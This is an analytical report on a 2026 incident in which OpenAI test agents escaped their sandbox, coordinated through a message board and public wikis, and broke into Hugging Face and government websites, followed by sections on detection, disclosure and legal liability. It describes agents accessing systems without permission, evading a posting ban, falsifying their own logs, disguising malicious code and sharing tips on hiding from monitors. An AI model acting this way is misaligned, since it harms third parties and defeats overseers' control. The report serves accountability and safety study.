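On 10 July, an agent found working logins for Hugging Face and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained private information from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent did the same and shared the method, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. Among 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents took part in all.

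The accounts differ on what the agents wanted. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI's report also stresses the search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, this was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. However, an AI model classified the motives, and the researchers had no time to check its classifications carefully.

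Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none did. A deployer shouldn't count on one agent to report the others, particularly when they run on the same model.

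### The size and speed of the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, or roughly 163 an hour. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The clerk in the earlier example, who takes 30 actions an hour, would need about 73 working days to take as many actions as the agents took in four and a half days. The agents averaged only 25 actions each, and together they were about sixteen times as fast as one person, which seems modest for a group of 700.

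The count is incomplete because Hugging Face reconstructed it from the logs of a single sandbox that the agents had used, which leaves out much of what they did elsewhere. It also includes actions that weren't aimed at Hugging Face, such as the 3,779 actions on 9 July, which noze attributes to the agents' escape and their preparations. The agents also put a great deal of effort into communication, sending one another over 70,000 messages and files in five days, or about ten a minute. None of these figures can be used as H, the number of harmful actions, in the formula.

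The clerk is also a poor comparison because few clerks could break into a technology company at all. The time the agents took to deepen their access is more informative. OpenAI reports that they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, over a weekend.

By the end, agents had run their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They had also collected many of the company's internal passwords and keys and downloaded four private collections of its code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models, datasets or distributed software, which many other organisations rely on. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it reported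 the incident to law enforcement.

Other third parties had even less to do with the test. The agents stored files in one person's account at another company. They also broke into an application that somebody was running on a rented computer and used the application as a base for the attack.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's report includes enough times to work out the delays.

| Date (UTC) | What happened | Who knew |
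|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission and leave one another messages | An OpenAI team sees some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the ExploitGym agents; on-call staff advise that the run needn't stop | OpenAI's responders |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI finds a serious compromise, makes repairs and resumes its cyber tests | OpenAI's responders |
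| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible | The public |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs | OpenAI's responders |
| 20 July | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident | Both companies |

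Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The agents first obtained private information from its servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, no more than about two and a half days later. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after that first intrusion and eleven and a half days after the agents had reached the internet. Even then, the alert concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's own systems.

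Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but couldn't stop them from trying to get into other organizations' systems. Only OpenAI could switch the agents off, so the detection delay, as defined here, was the longer one.

#### The missed chances

OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving two weeks before the break-in, when an alert went off on 27 June. The responders connected the alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the run continued. As at Knight Capital, people could see that something was wrong but had no rule requiring them to stop.

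They had another chance on 5 July, when they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. This time they took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight agents were on the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

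OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its methods for recognising such behaviour after learning what had happened, and a monitor usually does better on an incident its designers have already studied. The June responders also had an alert, but they lacked somebody willing to halt the test because of it.

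#### How the two companies made the connection

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to the 16th. Three days later OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, having found some of Hugging Face's credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach, and its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

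Attribution took four days from the public announcement and about nine from the break-in. It might have taken much longer if the agents had belonged to someone who had no security team or didn't want to be found. A victim may be able to work out little alone. When Hugging Face made its announcement, it had more than 17,000 recorded events but still couldn't say which model was behind them.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI had turned off those kinds of filters for its test, so in this incident they slowed only Hugging Face, the victim.

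#### How the attack ended

The attack had already lost most of its force by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The researchers suspect that some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. The damage might have been worse if those agents had kept running.

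OpenAI's own systems remained at risk for another week. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Agents can evidently hand over to one another without running at the same time. After the alert that day, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, compared with less than an hour at AISI. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI didn't stop all use of the main model until 25 July.

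### What six days of inside access could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much to read in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The computing was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, and OpenAI provided it free. Few victims of an agent could afford such an inquiry, and a small deployer might not be able to either.

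The researchers' access improved during the investigation. On the first visit, OpenAI initially gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and later about 200 more. They tested how complete this set was by taking messages from the board and checking whether the set included the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new test with 100 random messages, the researchers traced 99 to an agent in their data. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that the data covered a little over 90% of activity on the board.

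Without that test, they might have based their conclusions on less than a third of the evidence. The test worked because they had an independent record to compare with the transcripts. An investigator who receives only the files a company selects can't make that comparison.

#### Relying on the suspect

The agents that analysed the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, their summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

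Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that the analysing agents lied to them, but can't rule it out. They spot-checked the agents' work, which ran to over a thousand pages. The broad findings are fairly safe, since the message board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's logs all show a joint attack. More caution is needed with findings that depend on an AI model's interpretation of what an agent was thinking, such as how often agents tried to deceive people.

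The transcripts weren't perfectly reliable either. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had falsified entries to misrepresent what it had done. The agents were trying to fool the imaginary scorer, and every case the researchers found was an obvious small test. More skilful forgeries would have been harder to find. As in METR's list of incidents, no agent seems to have erased the evidence in its logs, but these agents came closer to doing so. Investigators can no longer assume that an agent's record of its own actions is accurate.

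#### What OpenAI kept out of the inquiry

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they cooperated and whether they hid what they were doing. The agreed period ended on 13 July, so it left out the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, how OpenAI handled the incident and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The researchers could therefore explain in detail how the agents behaved, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why it let the run continue on 27 June.

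OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment beyond the free computing. They admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their wording, but they stand by their findings. Any inquiry that depends on an invitation will face some of this pressure, and OpenAI deserves credit for sharing far more than it had to.

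### Tests by an outside contractor

OpenAI ran ExploitGym itself, but developers also use outside companies for testing. Breaches at three other developers, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all involved tests by one such contractor, Irregular.

A shared contractor, like a shared model, can cause correlated failures. If it reuses a flawed sandbox design for several clients, agents from all of them may get out, even if their models are unrelated. A contractor also makes it harder to establish who is accountable. The developer supplies the model, but the contractor may start the agent, and each may have only part of the record. A victim who traces an intruder to the contractor's computers still has to find out whose model it was and who had agreed to check the sandbox.

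Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts for breaches but missed a fourth case. Finding a handful of cases among so many transcripts is difficult even with an accurate search. If an AI model read them all and raised a false alarm on one in a thousand, people would have to review 141 harmless transcripts to find a few real breaches. A stricter threshold for flagging transcripts would save them work but might also discard one of the breaches.

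The size of a search is therefore a poor guide to whether it found everything. Wijk and colleagues could estimate what they were missing because they had the message board. A developer could make a similar estimate by checking whether its search had found the transcripts behind complaints from outside organisations. This would still miss any breach that the victim hadn't noticed.

### Test agents and released products

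OpenAI emphasises that the agents lacked safeguards that its customers' agents have. Its products include filters like those that AISI had switched off, and standing instructions to stay within the task. It also recommends having a second model automatically check risky actions before the agent takes them.

After the incident, OpenAI ran the same kind of test on agents using the instructions and scaffolding of Codex, its programming agent. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. The automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though testing this was outside their agreed scope.

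A hundredfold reduction would be a great improvement. If it applied evenly, 7 agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. But the harm might not fall by the same factor, because one agent found the logins and the first way in, and the rest could copy it. Seven agents might have taken longer to find them, or might never have found them. The result also comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in reassuring its customers, and it is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

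About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on sale. One of these Sol agents ran commands on a Hugging Face server after the method had appeared, and others read private data. So the released model could take part when its filters were off. The percentages don't show that it was less likely to do so, because they also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

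Most customers' agents work under very different conditions from those in the tests. Customers who ask an agent to book a hotel room don't assign it a hacking task, and OpenAI let some of its test agents reason far more than its products allow. The evidence applies better to a deployer that leaves many agents working on hard problems for days and lets them share what they find. It applies better still if the deployer has written its own instructions and scaffolding, because the protection OpenAI measured came from the instructions and scaffolding in Codex. Trajectory Labs' experiment is another reason for caution, because the model's built-in safeguards were on.

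The absence of safeguards is less informative about the danger from the tests themselves. Developers often test a model this way before outsiders know it exists. Hugging Face couldn't have prepared for this model by studying OpenAI's products. Its protection depended on OpenAI's sandbox and on the people who decided on 27 June to let the test continue.

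## Agent activity found from public traces, and how late it was disclosed

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could study OpenAI's agents closely because OpenAI let them read its records. Anyone without that access has to search the public web for traces left by agents. Several groups began doing this in the late summer of 2026. They found messages from agents on an old German wiki and a chemistry teacher's class website, and requests from agents to government sites in three countries. Most of this activity was months old when the public learned of it.

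### What a public record can establish

Four kinds of record have been useful, and they differ in how much they reveal about who ran an agent.

| Record | What it shows | Evidence of who ran the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history of a wiki (a site that visitors can edit) | The text and time of each change, and the name the editor gave | Weak, since anyone can type any name, but repeated names and phrases can link one site to another |
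| Server log | The internet address behind each request | Which company owns the machine, but not which customer was using it |
| Web archive (saves copies of pages) | Which page somebody asked it to save, and when | Very weak, because the archive visits the page for them |
| Scanning service (opens a suspicious link and reports what is there) | The link, the time and the result, if the scan was public | Very weak, for the same reason |

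Agents have used archives and scanning services to reach pages they couldn't open directly. When one of these services requests a page, the site logs the service's address, so the log may not help find the agent.

The group that found the German wiki included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd. After the Hugging Face breach, they wondered whether other agents were active on the internet. They asked an AI model to list kinds of websites where an agent might be able to leave a message, then worked through its suggestions, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026).

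### DSEwiki

DSEwiki, a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. On 24 May 2026, agents began posting lists of links there. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up what looked like spam. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

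The researchers think OpenAI gave the agents hard research questions with a time limit, and let them read the web but not post on it. The agents got around the ban on posting and left one another links, answers and advice. Some of the advice was about cheating on the tasks or hiding from human monitors. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, these had no hacking task.

Published counts of the agents' messages differ. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, gives more than 15,000 edits on DSEwiki. ICT Business gives nearly 17,000 edits by agents on the wiki and about 18,000 posts. According to Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*, the larger number covers all the public wikis in the researchers' wider analysis. Probably about 17,000 messages were on DSEwiki and another thousand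 or so were elsewhere, with Reuters' "more than 15,000" as a safe minimum. This split is uncertain because *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* places all 18,000 on DSEwiki.

The same article counts 3,700 different author names, or about five messages per name. The number of agents may differ, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

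#### One moderator against the agents

In the busiest week, the agents averaged nearly 1,900 edits a day. Just looking at each edit for ten seconds would have taken one person more than five hours a day. The site's operator spent hours cleaning up after the agents, according to Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

On 19 June one of the agents noticed that somebody was deleting posts in alphabetical order, and warned the others to look for a backup page with a name at the end of the alphabet. A simple spam program could also post 13,000 times in a week, but it probably wouldn't notice the order of the deletions.

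The next day, an agent posted a way around one of the limits on its sandbox, and within 14 minutes another replied that it worked. If every agent that knew of a discovery told one more every 14 minutes on average, the number that knew would at first double about every ten minutes. That is roughly four times as fast as in the earlier example. However, researchers are more likely to pick out a quick reply than a slow one, so the typical speed may have been lower.

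The moderator noticed the agents nine days after their first posts on the wiki but could only delete pages. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DSEwiki and five other affected wikis, said in September that OpenAI had not contacted him.

#### Whose agents they were

The researchers had several reasons to suspect OpenAI. About half the agents gave themselves names that suggested a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, was the source of 98.5% of the edits. The agents worked very quickly on narrow technical questions typical of the tests AI companies give their models. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly after the episode.

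A prankster could have invented the names, and Azure has many other customers. The visits are harder to dismiss, although employees of any AI company might be curious about a wiki full of agents. Together, the evidence made a strong circumstantial case, but the researchers couldn't prove it without OpenAI's records.

When Reuters asked for comment before publishing its story on 4 September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen. After publication, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company didn't say in its statement when it had learned of the activity.

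The statement did explain why OpenAI had kept quiet. The company regarded the episode as misalignment, a model's failure to do what people intend, and had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It usually published such findings in research documents, whereas it handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach. The distinction makes sense inside a laboratory, but it is less helpful to the volunteer moderator of a German wiki, who has to delete the pages and isn't sent the research documents.

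It remains unclear when OpenAI knew. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of the incident weeks before the story. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI, which the researchers take as a sign that employees noticed and shut the agents down. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI knew by 22 June, 74 days before the public did. But the agents could also have stopped because a scheduled run ended, and a deliberate shutdown doesn't easily explain the edits in July.

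Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation of the incident. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when.

### Requests to government websites

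The traces on DSEwiki were messages that agents had written. Researchers at Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, and their collaborators looked for requests that agents had sent through other services. In their first study, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), they used the public records of a scanning service and found about 30,000 scans, dated between November 2025 and September 2026, that may have come from agents.

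They grade this evidence by confidence, and are more confident about the activity from 6 March 2026 onward. It began with an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics, which tried increasingly elaborate methods as each one failed. From mid-April, the same approach appeared in thousands of requests, many of them for the same data that the DSEwiki agents were seeking. The scans also fell off on the same day as the wiki edits, which is good evidence of a common source because two unrelated groups would have little reason to stop together.

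The evidence from November 2025 is weaker. Somebody or something made bursts of requests for statistics on theme parks and Thai government data, but in a simpler way. Cable and colleagues think the whole sequence is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, though they don't claim to have proved it.

#### Three failed attempts

In May and June, agents that couldn't get the data they were looking for tried to break into three public sources: a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues link the Data USA and Australian attempts to the DSEwiki agents by their targets, methods and timing, but don't make the same direct link for the New Mexico attempt.

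The agents made only a few attempts on each site, and none appears to have worked. But the service lets users keep scans private, so a successful attempt could be missing from the public records.

#### The United States and Canada

A second study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), added records from a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights data about schools. The requests included one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt.

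The requests match a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well agents find obscure facts online. The question is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment. A person could probably answer it after looking at a few pages, but the agents averaged more than two requests a second over the day, perhaps because many of them were working on the same question. The department said it had observed no impact on its services.

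The archive doesn't record who was behind a request, but more than 10,000 of these requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI in the same way as the names on DSEwiki. Of those requests, 99.6% used the combination of search settings that the question calls for, which shows what the agents were trying to find out.

The case of Library and Archives Canada is less certain. The archive captured 899 requests about divorces between 1905 and 1911, 13 of which contained hacking attempts. Cable and colleagues say the behaviour resembles that of OpenAI's agents at about the same time, but they don't confidently attribute it to the company.

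Agents also probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. This fell short of hacking, though it sometimes broke the sites' rules. Cable and colleagues found no case in this second study's data in which an agent obtained information that wasn't already public. That is reassuring about the requests they could see, but events in Australia show why it is weak evidence about those they couldn't.

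On the day Transluce published its first study, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. California's later lawsuit against the company alleges that its models accessed non-public data on Australian government sites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The public scans had shown only a failed attempt on an Australian health site, so researchers who relied on them alone would have concluded that the agents had not got in.

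### What volunteers found on further sites

Once the DSEwiki data was public, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave it to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same names and phrases elsewhere. Within hours he was sharing sites that the original report hadn't mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

Satter and Seetharaman compared the work of six investigators or groups, whose totals varied. One had found at least 10 sites, another had found 18, and Von Arx's group had counted 23 that it considered credible. These totals can't be added together because many sites appear on more than one list. Reuters couldn't verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed there were more than 10 sites.

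Most of the activity found was small in scale. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to the chemistry class wiki between May and July. They exchanged over 100 messages about Iowa cancer statistics on some text-sharing sites. They also queried the FBI's crime data, which was public, using access keys that people had carelessly left online.

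Axios reports that much of this has no independent confirmation, and that volunteers haven't traced most of the new sites to any company. A long, unusual string of characters that appears on two sites on the same day is good evidence of a connection. A shared interest in Iowa's cancer statistics is weaker evidence, because students and journalists look them up too. After 4 September anyone could copy the agents' style as a joke, so a message is weak evidence unless it can be reliably dated to before then.

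Searchers could estimate how many sites they are missing by comparing independent lists. Biologists do something similar when they count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. If one group finds n₁ sites, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose the lists of 18 and 23 sites had 12 in common, a number invented for illustration. The group that listed 23 would then have found two thirds of the other group's sites. If it had also found two thirds of all the sites, the total would be about 35. But many of the real searchers started from the same DSEwiki data, so they would tend to find the same sites and miss the same ones, and this method would give too low a total.

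Organisations that run large sites can find more by searching their own records. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and reported on 5 October that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had edited its wikis without approval. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that ordinary readers wouldn't have seen the edits. The agents also tried and failed to break into a note-taking tool, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

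### When OpenAI told the people affected

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began reviewing what its agents had done elsewhere. It has about 50 petabytes of data to search, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. A single computer reading one gigabyte a second would need about 19 months. OpenAI can use many computers, but people still have to work out whether an odd request did any harm and whom to tell.

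OpenAI told ITPro, in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, that it has been dealing with the most serious effects on outsiders first and treats activity resembling spam as less severe. That order is sensible for a security team, but it means the owner of a small wiki is likely to hear late, if at all. OpenAI at first notified dozens of organisations. By 26 September the number had passed 100, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

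#### The Medicare portal

One of the affected sites was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the reported dates, an OpenAI agent got into the portal on 18 June, the company knew about it in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI discovered the activity at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after it took place, and told the government 10 to 40 days after that. Better monitoring could have led to earlier discovery, while the delay in telling the government depended on how long OpenAI took to check the facts and decide to write. The prime minister announced the matter publicly 13 days after the government was notified, and an Australian inquiry came later.

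The other cases took about as long to emerge.

| Site | Agents' activity | First known notice or publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSEwiki | From 24 May | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | 103 days |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Transluce told the department, 25 September | 100 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the government, 10 September | 84 days |
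| Wikimedia | May, if agents contributed to the outage | Wikimedia's own statement, 5 October | Over four months |

OpenAI may have sent private notices that nobody has reported, so some owners could have known earlier than the table suggests. By contrast, OpenAI says it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach the day after the two companies began working together. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep quiet for long.

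#### The 80 cases in California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and more than outside researchers had found.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made 27 of the cases public, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives 28. Both counts are roughly a third of the cases.

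OpenAI reported these 80 cases to the state, but they aren't 80 confirmed attacks. The number can't be compared directly with the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified, because the agents in a single case may affect several organisations or none. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

The lawsuit gives one company's value for s, the chance in the earlier formula that a noticed incident becomes public. For OpenAI's cases, s is about 0.34 (27 out of 80), or somewhat less if the true number of cases is well above 80. The value of d, the chance that anyone notices an incident, is still unknown.

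### Agents that leave no public trace

Public searches can find only agents that left public traces. An agent that reads a site without posting may appear only in that site's records. If it sends an email or changes a private database, outsiders have nothing to search. Moderators also delete messages, and many small sites don't keep their logs for long.

The agents on DSEwiki were unusually easy to find because they wrote thousands of messages on a wiki that hardly anyone else used, often under names that included "OpenAI". An agent that made one edit a day to a busy page under an ordinary name could escape notice indefinitely. So the known cases probably overrepresent agents that posted a lot and did little to hide.

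They may overrepresent OpenAI as well. The volunteers searched for messages like those already found from OpenAI's agents, so they were bound to find mostly OpenAI's agents. The lack of a similar trail from another developer might mean that its agents behave better, that they don't leave messages, or that nobody has yet found an example to search with.

OpenAI's internal records could help show how much the public searches miss. In November the company announced a pilot programme that would give METR, Transluce and two other organisations access to its internal systems, according to Inc. Russia. If the programme covers the relevant models and dates, Transluce could check what share of the agents' outside activity appeared in the public scans and archives. OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, and the comparison would apply only to OpenAI.

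## Who answers for an agent's act: the arguments and the law

OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it can afford to repair the damage. Yet four months later, no court had decided whether OpenAI had broken any law. Tracing an agent to the party that ran it is only part of accountability, and the rest depends on laws that legislators and judges mostly made with people in mind.

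### Four causes of an accountability gap

Suppose Marta sells an invoicing program and hires a marketing company whose agent promotes it online. The agent finds a lukewarm review by an accountant named Tom. It publishes an article falsely claiming that one of Marta's competitors pays him for bad reviews, and Tom loses a client worth $50,000. The marketing company is the deployer, Marta is the user and Tom is a third party.

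Tom may be unable to find out who ran the agent, because the article appeared on a free blog under a made-up name. American courts let him sue an unnamed defendant, known as a Doe, and then seek the account's records from the blog's host. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also names 100 Does, according to IBTimes UK. But the records may lead only to a rented server and a prepaid card. A stricter law wouldn't help, because Tom would still need a defendant. Scott Shambaugh had the same problem when the operator of the Matplotlib agent confessed without giving a name.

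Or Tom may find several parties who each contributed a little. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine an agent that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have done the shopping, and the airline could have insisted that a human confirm the purchase.

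Dividing the blame can leave a victim with nothing. If five parties each owed Tom $10,000 of his $50,000 loss, and each lawsuit cost him $15,000, he would lose money on every one. Many legal systems avoid this, at least for some kinds of harm, by letting the victim collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer, who must then pursue the others for their shares. Tom would then need only one lawsuit, which would leave him with $35,000.

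A different problem arises if nobody intended or foresaw the article. Marta wanted customers, the marketing company wanted to please Marta, and neither read the article before it appeared. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. If Tom is well known in his field, he may have to prove this about people who had never seen the article. A private person usually has to show only that somebody was careless, which is easier.

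Tom may also get an explanation and win his case but still receive no compensation. Marta may have only $2,000 in the bank, and the marketing company may be in a country that won't enforce the judgment. Compulsory insurance would help, as would a rule that let him claim from the developer, which probably has more money.

The Hugging Face breach is a simpler case than Tom's in most respects. OpenAI developed the models, ran the test and can pay. The dispute is about what it intended and should have foreseen. Hugging Face has also chosen not to sue, which is a practical obstacle.

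### The principle that somebody must answer

Shavit and colleagues propose that "at least one human entity" be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. Human entities include companies but not AI systems on their own. They argue that people who never expect to answer for a harm have little reason to spend money preventing it.

One proposal for deciding who should answer for an agent's act is that developers, deployers and users agree on what a prudent party in each role does. For example, a marketing company might be expected to have a person read anything its agent writes about a named individual. If the company skipped this step, it would answer for what the agent wrote.

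This method fails if everyone followed the agreed practices and the agent defamed Tom anyway, because it then identifies no responsible party, and the principle requires one. Choosing a party regardless could make someone answer for a harm they couldn't reasonably have prevented, which Shavit and colleagues themselves warn about.

One possible reply is to decide in advance who pays when nobody has been careless. If it were always the deployer, it could buy insurance and include the cost in its prices. This rule is called strict liability because it doesn't require proof of fault. It may be unfair to a careful deployer, but it is arguably less unfair than leaving the loss with Tom, who never agreed to deal with the agent. Shavit and colleagues stop short of recommending it and say they don't yet have strong views on how to structure accountability.

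The advocacy group behind one lawsuit against OpenAI argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. That is a version of OpenAI's own principle, but the company calls the lawsuit meritless. Its principle and its response may be consistent, because the principle covers only uncompensated harm. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that a company that doesn't sue may have recovered its losses privately, and outsiders can't tell.

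### Making the agent itself liable

A more radical solution is to make the agent a legal person, as a company is, so that Tom could sue it. Shavit and colleagues mention proposals to combine personhood with compulsory insurance, which would pay victims. This would cover acts that no human intended, since Tom wouldn't have to find a careless human. The insurance would also help if Marta had no money.

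People could use the agent to shift the blame. Suppose the law required each agent to carry $10,000 of insurance and made the agent the only defendant. Tom would have to bear $40,000 of his loss himself, while Marta would keep the customers the article brought her. The marketing company would have less reason to supervise its agents, because the most it could lose on each would be the insurance premium.

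A defender of personhood could reply that most countries already let companies limit their owners' liability because this encourages useful business, and that the law could require more insurance. But a company has directors whom a court can question, fine or disqualify. An agent has no savings or career to lose, and its deployer can delete it and start another in seconds. A fleet of 1,000 agents might also count as 1,000 separate defendants, each with its own small policy. Higher insurance limits would improve compensation but wouldn't give anyone a strong reason to be careful unless insurers charged careless deployers more.

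Giving agents legal duties need not shield the people behind them from liability. Under the rule of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Some scholars want to apply the same rule to the people and companies that use agents. But Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and an agent can't commit one unless it has legal duties it can breach. On this view, agents should have duties so that the humans behind them can be held liable.

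### Tying every agent to a legal person

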